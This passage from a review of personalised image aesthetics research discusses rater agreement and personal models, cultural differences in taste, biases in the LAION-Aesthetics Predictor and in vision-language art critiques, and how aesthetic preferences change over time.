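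Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, point out that earlier work on PARA mainly used pooled correlations, which simple adjustments of this kind raise. They don't give the size of the effect on PARA, but Leder and colleagues' study of abstract paintings in Vienna gives an idea of it. Shared taste made up 16% of the variance in that study's ratings, and differences between raters' averages made up 13%. A perfect consensus score would have a pooled correlation of √0.16, or 0.40. Adding each rater's average would raise it to √0.29, or 0.54, even though the model would still rank the paintings in the same order for every rater.

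A rater's average rating partly reflects how much the person enjoys pictures, but it can't help to choose between two pictures for that person. Ryu and Yanaka therefore calculate correlations separately for each person and average them, as do Maerten and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and *XPASS-Vis*.

With that problem removed, Ryu and Yanaka asked how much a person's own ratings add. They took the internal numbers that existing image-and-language models compute for a picture and fitted a simple weighted sum of them to 100 of one person's ratings. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of sum to the average ratings of those 100 pictures. They did this for 200 people from PARA and 200 from LAPIS and tested each on 50 other pictures. The results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL 4B, are typical:

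| | Photographs (PARA) | Artworks (LAPIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, fitted to average ratings | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Rank correlation, fitted to the person's ratings | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Personal ratings helped a lot for artworks but hardly changed the order of the predictions for photographs. They did bring the predicted scores for photographs closer to the actual ones by allowing for harsh and lenient raters. The order changed little partly because PARA's raters mostly agree with the average, which leaves less to personalise. For the 50 PARA raters who agreed with the average least, Ryu and Yanaka found that personal ratings raised the correlation for another model, Gemma 3 4B, from 0.42 to 0.46.

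A hundred ratings is a lot to ask of someone, and on photographs the method did worse with only ten than with no personalisation. The sum fitted to ten personal ratings reached a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.45 for the sum fitted to ten average ratings and 0.57 for Qwen3-VL 4B's direct ratings. For artworks, even ten personal ratings did better than ten average ones, by 0.39 to 0.34, and the model's direct ratings reached only 0.18. Its internal numbers supported a correlation of 0.57 for artworks, so it had computed much more information relevant to people's taste than its direct ratings conveyed.

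### Predictions by other people

People often guess each other's taste, so their guesses are a natural standard for a model. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, from May 2026, compared human and model predictions of the taste of 30 people, all in their twenties and 25 of them men. Each person rated 300 photographs from PARA on a scale of 1 to 5, in half-point steps. The researchers set aside 45 of these photographs for the test and used the other 255 to build a model of that person's taste.

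Each participant also answered 35 questions from an AI interviewer about what they liked in pictures and in life generally, and the interviewer adapted its questions to their answers. A language model then used the interviews and the photographs whose ratings a first attempt had predicted badly to write descriptions that might explain each person's taste. Another language model scored how well each description fitted each photograph. The final system combined those scores with the prediction of an ordinary image network tuned on the same person's ratings.

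Five other participants predicted each person's ratings. They saw all 255 rated photographs and a summary of the interview, wrote down what they thought the person liked, and then guessed the 45 test ratings. Their average error was larger than that of every automatic method, including one that gave each photograph the average rating of the 29 other participants. The AI system was more accurate than even the best of the five guessers for 22 of the 30 people.

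The human guessers tended to guess too high when they liked a photograph more than the other person did, and too low when they liked it less. This held in every comparison but one. Their own taste apparently influenced their guesses even when they had 255 examples of the other person's taste in front of them.

The interviews contributed little. The full system's average error was 0.549 points, compared with 0.552 without the interviews. The image network alone had an average error of 0.561, which the full system improved on by 2.3%. The network alone also beat the best of the five guessers for 22 people, so most of the advantage over humans came from learning from 255 ratings. The full system helped more with photographs that people gave the top score of 5, where its error was on average 21% lower than the network's, but there were only 59 of those.

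The system also came closer to people's original ratings than they did themselves when they rated the same photographs again more than two weeks later. The paper suggests that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than their future self can. But there is a simpler explanation. Both of a person's ratings contain error:

first rating = lasting taste + first error

second rating = lasting taste + second error

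A model that captured someone's lasting taste perfectly would miss their first rating only by the error in that rating. Their second rating misses the first by the difference between two errors, which is typically √2, or about 1.4, times as large. The perfect model's error would therefore be about 29% smaller than the second rating's, so a model that misses part of the person's taste can still predict the first rating better than their second rating does. The result is good evidence that the ratings are noisy, but it doesn't imply that the system's account of what people like is more accurate than their own.

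### From paintings to clothes and landscapes

If taste carried over from one kind of picture to another, a person could rate some paintings and get good predictions for clothes. *XPASS-Vis* tested this. Each rater scored about 230 artworks, 210 fashion photographs and 210 landscapes, in alternating batches so that they would apply similar standards to all three.

A personal model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.47 with a person's ratings when the model was trained on ratings of the same kind of picture. The correlation was only 0.145 when a model trained on one kind of picture was applied directly to another. The researchers tried eight adaptation methods, which use unrated pictures of the new kind to make the model's internal descriptions of the two kinds more alike. The best method reached an average of 0.28. Moving from artworks to landscapes gave the highest correlation,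 about 0.36, and predictions for fashion were the weakest, reaching at most about 0.23.

Shared taste could account for all of the 0.28. The researchers note that it is about 60% of 0.47 and call this encouraging evidence that personal taste transfers between kinds of picture. However, a general model that knew nothing about the individual reached 0.42 by learning from other people's ratings of the kind of picture being predicted. If even part of what people in general like about paintings also applies to landscapes, a model could reach 0.28 without carrying over anything personal.

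A more direct test would predict one rater's taste in clothes with two models, one trained on her own ratings of paintings and the other on another rater's. If her own model predicted better, something personal must have carried over from paintings to clothes. The dataset has the ratings needed for this test.

Ryu and Yanaka's results suggest that transfer is difficult even within art. They split each LAPIS rater's pictures into figurative and abstract works, trained models on one group and tested them on the other. The predictions were only slightly better than those from asking the models directly. Higashi found that these raters differ most in how much they like abstract art, which could explain the result, because someone's ratings of figurative works alone can't show how much they like abstract ones.

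They also gave a specialised personal model 100 of each person's ratings of artworks. The model had done very well on PARA's photographs, with a correlation of 0.62, but it reached only 0.21 on artworks, compared with 0.57 for their simple sums based on a general-purpose image-and-language model. General-purpose models are trained on many kinds of pictures, so they may capture features of artworks that a model trained on photographs misses.

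### Whether age, education or personality helps

A profile that worked would let a service predict the taste of someone who had never rated anything. Chen, Strafforello and colleagues found some evidence that groups differ. They compared the rating distributions of different groups in PARA and LAPIS, and identified education and experience with art and photography as key factors in how ratings differed.

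Maerten and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the users in each age group and used the result, with the group's demographic details, to steer an image generator. The images made for younger users consistently had more saturated colours. They conclude that general models, which also tend to favour saturated images, have learned the tastes of particular groups of raters. However, they didn't check whether younger people prefer the images made for them, so the difference in saturation could come from a few young raters with strong tastes or from how the model represents age.

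Profiles have added little to predictions for individuals. Four results point the same way:

- In the figures that Yang and colleagues list for PARA, adding personality raised the correlation from 0.695 to 0.705, and adding experience with art raised it to 0.698.
- Ryu and Yanaka trained a specialised model on PARA with and without rater profiles. The rank correlation was 0.62 both times, though the profiles did make the predicted scores more accurate, presumably because they helped to predict how generously a person rates.
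- When Maerten and colleagues removed demographic details from their model, the correlation fell by 0.008 for new users and rose by 0.017 for known ones.
- In *XPASS-Vis*, three chatbots (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash) predicted ratings from a picture and a written profile, without seeing any of the person's ratings. Their correlations averaged between 0.24 and 0.28, well below the 0.42 of the general model, which ignored who was rating.

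These results fit Higashi's failure to recover people's age, sex or interest in art from the numbers that summarised their taste.

The findings about groups and individuals are compatible. Suppose younger people like saturated colours more than older people do, by an average of 0.4 standard deviations. With a few hundred raters in each group, the difference would be easy to detect. But if the groups are the same size, age would account for only about 4% of the variation in how much people like saturation. Someone who used age to guess whether a person's liking for saturation was above or below the midpoint between the group averages would be right about 58% of the time. The difference may therefore matter a great deal when a developer decides whose ratings to average, but help little in predicting one person's ratings.

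Yang and colleagues present more favourable evidence about personality. They clustered PARA's raters by how each person's ratings affected the model, and found that the clusters differed in personality. One was high in agreeableness, for instance, and another in extraversion and neuroticism. But their method uses a written description of each rater's personality to help choose which pictures to learn from. Raters with similar personalities would therefore tend to get similar pictures, and could end up in the same cluster without having similar taste.

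Profiles can also do harm if a model treats a group's supposed taste as everyone's. *AesBiasBench* (2025) examined how image-and-language models judge pictures in relation to viewers' gender, age and other attributes. According to Ryu and Yanaka's summary, it found that the models tend to align too closely with particular demographic groups. Such a model could do worse than one with no information about the viewer when that viewer's taste is unusual for their age or gender.

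### Who gains from a personal model

An average improvement can hide losses for some users. Goree and colleagues looked for such losses among the 165 people who compared AADB photographs for their study. Each participant judged 100 pairs, either choosing one photograph or answering that they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither, or found the two too different to compare. The researchers trained a personal model for each participant on 20 pairs that everyone saw and tested it on 80 pairs that only that participant saw.

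They used the 2017 method, with its general score and personal correction. The general score alone predicted 42.6% of participants' answers, and the original AADB averages predicted 42.7%. Blind guessing would get about a third, since there were three possible answers (the first photograph, the second or no preference). Fitting the correction to a person's 20 training pairs didn't significantly change the average accuracy, but it doubled the standard deviation across participants, from 6.5 percentage points to 12.9. The personal model predicted some people's answers much better than the general score did, and other people's much worse. The people it worked well for were not those whose answers the general score had already predicted well.

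Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, which could explain most of the general score's spread but not the personal model's. That larger spread may not come entirely from differences in taste, because a model that has learned each person's habits can more easily predict someone who usually answers "no preference" than someone who nearly always picks a photograph.

Goree and colleagues then looked for factors that predicted whether a participant's choice would agree with the original AADB averages. None of the demographic characteristics they had recorded, including age, gender, race and education, made a significant difference. The content of the photographs mattered more. Choices matched the averages more often when a classifier detected a brown bear or a monarch butterfly in one of the photographs, and less often when it detected a rifle, a mask or a military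 uniform. But all the factors together accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in whether choices matched the averages, so they were almost useless for predicting a match.

Of the participants who answered a question about how they had chosen, 59 said they relied more on what a photograph showed, 21 on its style and 73 on both. One participant said they always picked the dogs. A model with 20 examples has to infer both how a viewer chooses and what that viewer likes, and it is partly a matter of chance whether any of the 20 pairs includes a dog.

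Goree and colleagues recommend testing personal models with the people who will use them instead of relying on benchmark averages. A service could also hold back some of each user's answers for testing, and keep the general score for anyone whose answers the personal model predicts less accurately. But this check needs more answers than most users will give. If a service held back 10 of a user's 20 comparisons, its accuracy estimate for that user would have a 95% margin of error of about 30 percentage points, far larger than most reported gains from personalisation.

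## Raters from different cultures

Few people will rate a hundred pictures to get a personal model, so most users see scores learned from someone else's ratings. Where those raters lived would hardly matter if people everywhere had much the same general taste. Psychologists were already testing whether they do in the 1960s, by comparing Americans' judgments of art with those of Japanese potters and of the BaKwele, a people of central Africa.

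### What people agree on

*Cross-cultural empirical aesthetics* (Che, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reviews the field and concludes that people from different cultures base their preferences on a common set of features. *The role of expertise and culture in visual art appreciation* (Darda and Cross, 2022) lists symmetry, contrast, colour, brightness, complexity and proportion as examples. But two groups can respond to the same feature and still like different pictures, if one prefers complex paintings and the other simple ones.

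In *Cross-cultural comparison of beauty judgments in visual art using machine learning analysis* (2024), Mikuni, Spee and colleagues asked 102 Japanese-speaking students in Tokyo and 83 German-speaking students in Vienna to rate 54 Western paintings for beauty and for 17 attributes, such as harmony and brushwork. For each group, they trained a model to predict a student's beauty rating of a painting from that student's attribute ratings of it. Both groups found paintings more beautiful if they also rated them as harmonious, colourful and positive in mood. The German speakers also found paintings more beautiful if they rated them as complex, but the Japanese speakers found such paintings less beautiful.

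The shared preferences are plausible, but students supplied both sets of ratings, and someone who enjoys a painting may call it harmonious for that reason. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks, because the statistical comparison between the groups tested how much each attribute mattered, and the researchers read the direction of its effect from a plot for each group. They suggest that Zen ideas about simplicity explain the Japanese preference, but didn't measure whether the students held such ideas. The Japanese students also took part online because of the pandemic, while the Viennese students took part in a laboratory.

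Darda and Cross cite earlier evidence that people interested in art agree with each other whatever their culture. But comparing experts with experts makes agreement more likely. A potter and a museum curator have both spent years looking closely at made objects, and may share habits of judgment that their neighbours lack.

Darda and Cross recruited art experts and non-experts from both India and the West to separate the effects of expertise and culture. Experts, who worked in art or had a master's degree in it, made up 21 of the 45 Indian participants and 21 of the 47 Western ones. Everyone rated 35 Indian and Western paintings from 1 to 5 for beauty and liking. Overall, the odds of a higher beauty rating were nearly four times as high for paintings of something recognisable as for abstract ones. Indian experts, Indian non-experts and Western non-experts all shared this preference, but Western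 experts did not. Expertise clearly weakened the preference among Westerners but had no detectable effect among Indians.

The researchers also expected people to favour art from their own culture, but found no such bias for paintings. In a second experiment, 90 people rated clips of ballet and of Bharatanatyam, an Indian classical dance, performed by one dancer trained in both. Only people without dance expertise favoured their own tradition. Participants may have shown no bias for paintings because they had trouble telling where the paintings came from. They correctly identified 55% of the Indian paintings and 70% of the Western ones, when guessing would give 50%.

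The choice of images limits what this study can show about agreement. Darda and Cross started with 120 paintings and kept those that an earlier group had rated most alike for familiarity, complexity and emotional effect. Matching the paintings helps isolate the effect of abstraction, but it also removes some of the differences that might have divided Indian and Western viewers. The groups were also too small to test reliably how culture and expertise interact, and the researchers call those results exploratory.

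### How the mix of raters sets the score

When groups do differ, a mean score depends on how many ratings came from each. Suppose that northerners and southerners rate two pictures:

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Northerners' mean | 7 | 5 |
| Southerners' mean | 4 | 8 |
| Pool with 90% northerners | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Pool with equal numbers | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The averages of 6.7 and 5.5 for picture A don't match either group's opinion of it. The mix of raters also determines which picture ranks higher, so the order can reverse without anyone's taste changing. A ranks higher when northerners supply more than two-thirds of the ratings, and B ranks higher when they supply less.

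A group's influence depends on its share of the ratings, which can differ from its share of the raters. If the pool has equal numbers of northerners and southerners but each northerner rates nine times as many pictures as each southerner, the result is the 90:10 mix.

Groups can also differ in how generously they score. Darda and Cross found that Indian participants gave higher ratings overall, with about three times the odds of a higher beauty rating. If both groups rate every picture, a consistent difference doesn't change the ranking because it raises every picture's average equally. But if each group mostly rates art from its own country, the more generous group's art will rank higher. Rescaling each person's ratings to a common average would fix this, but it would also remove some real differences in how much people like the art.

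### Two pools and the same artworks

A direct way to see the effect of the rater pool is to have two pools judge the same pictures. The raters of *XPASS-Vis* judged 2,345 artworks that the LAPIS raters had also judged. Higashi analysed both datasets with the same models, giving each model 100 of a person's ratings:

| | LAPIS raters | XPASS-Vis raters |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in correlation from personal weights that keep the group's signs | 0.123 | 0.028 |
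| Further gain from letting the weights reverse | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Raters whose weights point against their group's overall | 9.6% | 3.1% |

The LAPIS figures cover all 11,723 works in the dataset, but the difference remained when Higashi tested LAPIS raters on only the shared works. When a model trained on the *XPASS-Vis* raters was applied to LAPIS raters, personal weights still raised the correlation by 0.085. The smaller *XPASS-Vis* pool doesn't explain the difference either, because personal weights still raised the correlation by 0.093 when Higashi cut LAPIS down to 129 raters with about as many ratings each.

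The two pools therefore differed in how much their members disagreed, but on average they seem to have liked similar things. A model that gave everyone the same weights predicted an *XPASS-Vis* rater's scores almost as well when it had learned from LAPIS raters (a correlation of 0.466) as when it had learned from other *XPASS-Vis* raters (0.473). The LAPIS model had many more ratings to learn from, which may hide some of the difference in taste.

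Higashi concludes that the difference in the table could come from culture, recruitment, age or the rating scale, and that two samples can't separate these causes. The *XPASS-Vis* pool consists of 87 people from Japan, 41 from China and one from Korea. The researchers recruited most of them through the mailing list of one Japanese research institute, and all had to know enough Japanese to follow the instructions. People who work or study at the same institute may have more similar tastes than the general public in any country. *XPASS-Vis* raters also used a 7-point scale, while LAPIS raters used one from 0 to 100, and they rated artworks in alternation with clothes and landscapes.

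### How one widely used predictor was made

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor shows how a small and unusual rater pool can have wide influence. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded the non-profit LAION in 2021 to create open datasets and models. Taylor and colleagues used a blog post, the published code and data, and an unlisted video found through LAION's chat server to reconstruct how he built the predictor.

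The predictor relies on CLIP, an existing model that turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. A small network converts a picture's list into a score, which LAION describes as a prediction of how much people would say they like the image on a scale from 1 to 10. Schuhmann trained this network on three datasets:

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
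| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Raters | Photo contest voters | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 LAION volunteers |
| Pictures | Contest photographs | AI-generated images | Images from the web |

Simulacra Aesthetic Captions came from a chat program that let volunteers generate pictures and rate them. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. According to the dataset's documentation, participants probably live mostly in the United States and Europe, and their taste is "going to lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". LAION collected LAION-Logos to help the predictor judge images that contain text, and documented it in one sentence. In both datasets, at least half of the images have only one rating, so there are no other ratings to average out the rater's taste or error.

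Schuhmann made the main design choices by eye. In the video, he says that he chose the simple network because it "worked best just from visual inspection", and that he included each dataset once because this suited his "subjective taste". Including each dataset once greatly changed the mix of raters. Multiplying the number of images by the average number of ratings per image gives about 54 million ratings for AVA and about 215,000 for the other two datasets together. But the predictor learned from one average rating per image. If every image counted equally, the two smaller datasets supplied 0.4% of the ratings but 40% of the training targets. The 50 most active volunteers would account for roughly 30% of the targets, and all of AVA's voters for 60%.

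The three datasets also measured different things. AVA's voters judged entries to themed contests, and its creators found that entries on unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to score lower. The predictor may therefore have learned to give lower scores to frightening pictures even when they suited their theme. Taylor and colleagues describe the result as a model designed to the taste of one white Western man. His taste settled the design, but the scores came from other people, mostly voters on a photography site. Taylor and colleagues infer that those voters were mostly Western too, because the site was in English and less than a third of the world's population used the internet at the time.

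### Which images score highly

LAION used the predictor to select about 1.2 billion captioned images with scores of at least 4.5. Researchers often use a subset of about 625,000 images that scored at least 6.5. Taylor and colleagues found that captions mentioning women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more common in this subset than expected by chance, and captions mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less common.

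Captions are an imperfect guide to what pictures show because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, people seldom mention that someone in a photograph is white. Captions mentioning Asian or African people were overrepresented compared with those mentioning Europeans, but this may not mean that the predictor favours pictures of Asian and African people.

They therefore turned to art collections with detailed records. They scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and only 177 reached 6.5. These included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese printmakers known for landscapes, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. No work from Africa, Oceania, the ancient Americas, Egypt or the Islamic world reached 6.5.

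Taylor and colleagues call this an imperial gaze, meaning that the predictor rates the world's art by white Western taste. They don't consider the Japanese prints an exception, because Western artists have long been fascinated by Asian art. They also acknowledge that the predictor may simply give higher ratings to flat pictures of recognisable things.

### Culture or medium

The museum's departments differ in what kinds of objects they hold as well as in where those objects came from. The published figures for each department allow a rough test of which matters more:

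| Department | Images | Median score | Share scoring at least 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% |

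The predictor seems mainly to penalise photographs of three-dimensional objects, which were probably rare in its training data. European paintings score a point higher than European sculpture and decorative arts, which score almost the same as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. If works in that last department reached 6 as rarely as European sculpture and decorative arts do, we would expect about two to reach it, with a 14% chance of none. Greek and Roman art has the lowest median score of any department, although Western taste has prized it for centuries.

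The second art collection supports the same conclusion. Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose artists are mostly Western. Median scores were about 5.9 for cityscapes, portraits and landscapes but 4.94 for abstract paintings, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, had 208 of 214 works at 6.5 or above, while Picasso had one of 762. A preference for recognisable scenes thus affects how Western artists rank against each other, and would also lower the scores of any tradition that makes fewer such scenes.

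This doesn't rule out a penalty for culture itself. Departments are crude categories. Islamic Art, for example, contains manuscript paintings as well as ceramics and carpets. The museum's records make a better test possible, one that compares paintings with paintings and bowls with bowls.

Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026), in *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, argue for this kind of control in an audit of 743 works from the same museum, which tested whether CLIP rates art by women lower than art by men. They measured how much better each image matched phrases such as "an important masterpiece of fine art" than phrases such as "a minor, forgettable work of art". Museums hold few large sculptures by women, because academies and guilds long kept women out. If a model scored sculptures differently from paintings, an audit that ignored medium could therefore mistake that difference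 for gender bias.

The argument is sound, but the study didn't observe such an effect. Singh and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women, before or after adjusting for medium, century and image shape. Together, these factors explained less than 2% of the variation in scores. The sample was also poorly suited to testing the effect of medium, because 553 of the 743 works were paintings and only six were sculptures, all by men. The LAION predictor takes its input from CLIP but has its own scoring network, so medium can strongly affect one and barely affect the other.

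Singh and colleagues also propose that museum search engines correct their scores by comparing each work's score with the average for its medium. The search engine would then compare a carved mask with other carvings instead of with oil paintings. This would remove a general penalty for sculpture, but not any penalty for African carvings compared with European ones.

If a developer used the score as a filter, a threshold of 6 would keep a fifth of the museum's European paintings and nothing from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. A generator trained on that selection would have few examples of art from those regions, even if something other than culture caused the gap in scores.

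### When models write about art

Some developers now use general-purpose AI models to judge images, so it matters how well those models understand art from different traditions. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026), Yu, Wen and colleagues had 15 models write critiques of 294 artworks from six traditions. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared each critique with one by a human expert and scored it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and depth. The researchers adjusted the overall scores to match human experts' scores more closely.

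The models' critiques of Chinese art scored 0.39 points lower on average than their critiques of Western art, and 13 of the 15 models scored lower on Chinese art. The gap was largest for GPT-4o-mini, at 1.08 points, and absent for GPT-5.2. It was relatively larger when Yu and colleagues compared only landscapes, so differences in subject matter don't explain it. The weaker models could generally describe what a picture showed but had more trouble explaining its symbolism, history and philosophy.

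These scores measure the quality of the models' critiques and don't show that the models considered Chinese paintings less beautiful. A model could write a shallow critique of a painting and rate it highly. The gap is still a reason for caution about AI judges, because a model that misses what a Chinese landscape painter was trying to do has less to base a rating on.

The result also depends on a single AI judge. When Yu and colleagues tried pairs of judges, the judges in each pair disagreed badly about the scores. To check whether the judge was biased, they removed the label giving the artwork's culture in a trial with 50 works, and the gap grew slightly. They take this to rule out bias, but the judge could still read the critiques, which would usually make the culture obvious.

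### Three remedies and the variation within cultures

A developer worried about whose taste a model has learned could balance the rater pool. The simplest method is to average the ratings within each culture and then average the results, so that a few very active volunteers can't dominate. Someone must still decide how much each culture counts. India and Austria could have equal weight, or India could have more than 150 times as much because of its larger population. Where cultures disagree, balancing produces a compromise like the 5.5 for picture A, which is too low for northerners and too high for southerners.

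Balancing the raters also doesn't change which pictures they rate. If a training set contains hardly any carved masks, its raters can't teach a model how to judge masks, wherever the raters live. But adding more such art can harm the artists who made it. Taylor and colleagues note that the highest-scoring LAION images come disproportionately from sites where independent artists show and sell their work. Those artists never agreed to train generators that may compete with them.

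Training a separate model for each culture avoids the compromise, since northerners would get 7 for picture A and southerners would get 4. This makes sense when people agree within a culture and differ between cultures, but the little evidence available for art suggests the opposite. Training on the *XPASS-Vis* raters' own consensus instead of the LAPIS raters' improved the correlation by only 0.007. Within the *XPASS-Vis* pool, private taste in art mattered at least as much as shared taste. Experts and non-experts among Darda and Cross's Western participants also differed over abstract painting.

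Even when two cultures' average scores differ widely, many people's scores are closer to the other culture's average. Suppose southerners' scores for picture A follow a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. About 23% of southerners would score it above 5.5, the midpoint between the two groups' averages. A model trained on southerners' scores would predict these people's scores poorly, and nationality may be as weak a guide to individual taste as age and education have been. Separate models could still help with art that one group knows well and another has hardly seen, but none of these studies tested this.

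Developers could also state whose judgments a score predicts. LAION, for example, could label its predictor as an estimate of the average scores given by photo contest voters, 294 AI enthusiasts and 18 volunteers. The label would be accurate however much people within a culture disagree, because it doesn't present the scores as a culture's judgment. Adding it would take almost no work, although Taylor and colleagues doubt that companies will want to admit that a rival's model may suit some users better.

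Taylor and colleagues propose replacing general aesthetic scores with descriptions of particular qualities. They suggest that the LAION predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism, but their results don't fit that label well. Impressionist paintings had a median score of 5.89, about the same as realist paintings at 5.87, and a third of the museum's top-scoring works were woodblock prints. "Recognisable scenes of people, cities and landscapes" would be closer. Descriptions need testing as much as scores do, and even an accurate one wouldn't restore pictures that a filter had already removed.

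## Taste that changes over time

A developer who states whose judgments a score predicts should also state when those people gave them. Average ratings may differ between two years for any of four reasons. Individuals may have come to like different things. The public's taste may have shifted without anyone changing their mind, because young people grew up and old people died. The researchers may have asked different kinds of people. Or the images that raters use for comparison may have improved, so a picture that once looked impressive now looks ordinary.

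### Rating the old images again

Suppose that raters in 2022 gave a set of AI-generated images an average of 5.4, and raters in 2026 give a newer set 6.2. The images seem to have improved by 0.8 points. But the 2026 raters also score the old set, and they give it only 5.0:

| | Old images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in 2022 | 5.4 | – |
| Raters in 2026 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

change in average = improvement in the images + change in the standard

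6.2 − 5.4 = (6.2 − 5.0) + (5.0 − 5.4)

0.8 = 1.2 − 0.4

By the standard of 2026, the new images are 1.2 points better than the old ones, but scores rose by only 0.8 because raters had become stricter. Re-rating the old images, which now score 5.0, is the only way to detect this. Without that score, the same rise could come from a real improvement of 0.8 and an unchanged standard, or from an improvement of 0.3 and more generous raters. The raters of 2022 never saw the new images and might have valued them differently.

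Re-rating doesn't explain why the standard changed, and the change might only reflect who took part. If people's personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the averages of two groups of 20 from the same population will typically differ by about 0.25 points, however many images they rate. Researchers therefore need large groups, recruited in the same way and given the same instructions. Asking some of the original raters to score the images again would show whether individuals had changed.

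A separate test could check whether the better new images lowered the scores of the old ones. Some new raters would see only the old images, and others would see old and new images mixed together. If the first group still gives the old images 5.4, the drop to 5.0 comes from comparison with the new images, and people's taste may not have changed.

If every image's score dropped by 0.4, their order would stay the same, so a model trained on the old scores would still rank them correctly. The ranking goes wrong when scores drop more for some kinds of image than for others, for instance if glossy fantasy portraits drop by a point and plain photographs don't drop at all.

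Pairwise choices need a similar link between old and new images. The Bradley–Terry model estimates only the differences between scores, so scores from two collections can't be compared if nobody has judged images from one against images from the other. If people compare old images with new ones and choose the new one 80% of the time, the new images typically score higher by about ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.4.

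### How steady one person's taste is

Most of the evidence about individuals covers only weeks. Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, had 76 people aged 3 to 99 arrange sets of eight pictures from least to most favourite. The sets were landscapes and portraits, as paintings and as photographs. Two weeks later the same people arranged them again, without having known that they would. The table shows how many places the average picture moved:

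| Age | People | Places moved per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 13 | 2.06 |
| 7–9 | 9 | 1.20 |
| 11–16 | 11 | 1.32 |
| 20–22 | 16 | 1.07 |
| 30 and over | 12 | 1.21 |
| Elderly (average age 74) | 15 | 1.69 |
| Random order | | 2.63 |

Pugach and colleagues conclude that taste is rather unstable at all ages and steadiest in early to middle adulthood. But the study tested different people at each age, so the results don't show how anyone's taste develops over a lifetime. The elderly participants also lived in Austria, while the others lived in the United States.

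A person who ranks the same pictures differently after two weeks has not necessarily changed taste, because rating error also makes pictures swap places. If taste were drifting, agreement between sessions would keep falling as the gap grew, whereas error alone would lower it about as much after a day as after a year. Earlier studies that Pugach and colleagues review suggest little drift. In Hönekopp's study, ratings of faces made a week apart correlated at 0.74. In another, nine adults' preferences among geometric shapes correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 after about five months. There is no sign in these figures that a person's taste changes much within half a year, though the samples are small and the studies used different images.

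Pugach and colleagues instead suggest that reliability falls rapidly over days. Their evidence includes an average rank correlation of 0.27 between their two sessions, but this figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Pictures moved an average of 1.44 places across all participants, and a rough calculation suggests that a shift of that size usually goes with a correlation of about 0.65.

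Their review also addresses the worry that test–retest reliability may be inflated by people repeating scores they remember. People with Alzheimer's disease remembered pictures much worse than healthy people of the same age, but their preferences were about as steady for many types of picture. Steady preferences therefore don't seem to depend much on remembering earlier answers.

### Seeing a picture repeatedly

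Taste can also change through familiarity. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even if they don't remember the encounters, an effect psychologists call "mere exposure". Cutting (2003) tested it with 66 pairs of Impressionist works, each pair by the same artist and similar in subject, style and date. Cutting and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and counted how often each picture appeared, finding 4,232 reproductions in 980 books.

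Students preferred the more often reproduced picture 59% of the time, although they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures. Exposure could explain this preference, but publishers could also be reproducing better paintings more often. Children aged 6 to 9, who had seen little Impressionist art, chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time, which fits an effect of exposure. But children may also judge paintings differently. They seemed to like bright colours, and their choices didn't match the adults'.

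A classroom experiment gives stronger evidence. During 21 lectures, Cutting showed another class the pictures from 51 of the pairs for about two seconds each, without comment. The less reproduced picture of each pair appeared four times and the other once. The students later preferred the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% in a class that had not seen the pictures in lectures. About eight seconds of viewing, spread over a term, apparently cancelled the advantage of the better-known pictures. Quality alone can't explain that change, though it could explain part of the original preference.

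Exposure doesn't always increase liking. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Moore and colleagues used much the same method with landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose cosy scenes critics despise. Students who had seen the Kinkades more often liked them less. Their liking for the Millais paintings didn't fall, and the University of Leeds' announcement, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, reports that it rose. The researchers take this as a sign that quality matters as well as familiarity.

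In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting replied that one bad painter can't stand for all bad art. A convincing test would need at least two good and two bad painters from the same period, but choosing them is difficult. Meskin and colleagues considered Armen Eloyan as another bad painter for follow-up experiments, then dropped his work because they had started to like it. If researchers count paintings as bad only when liking for them falls, the experiment is bound to show that people tire of bad paintings. This doesn't affect the Kinkade result, but it would undermine any follow-up that chose its paintings this way.

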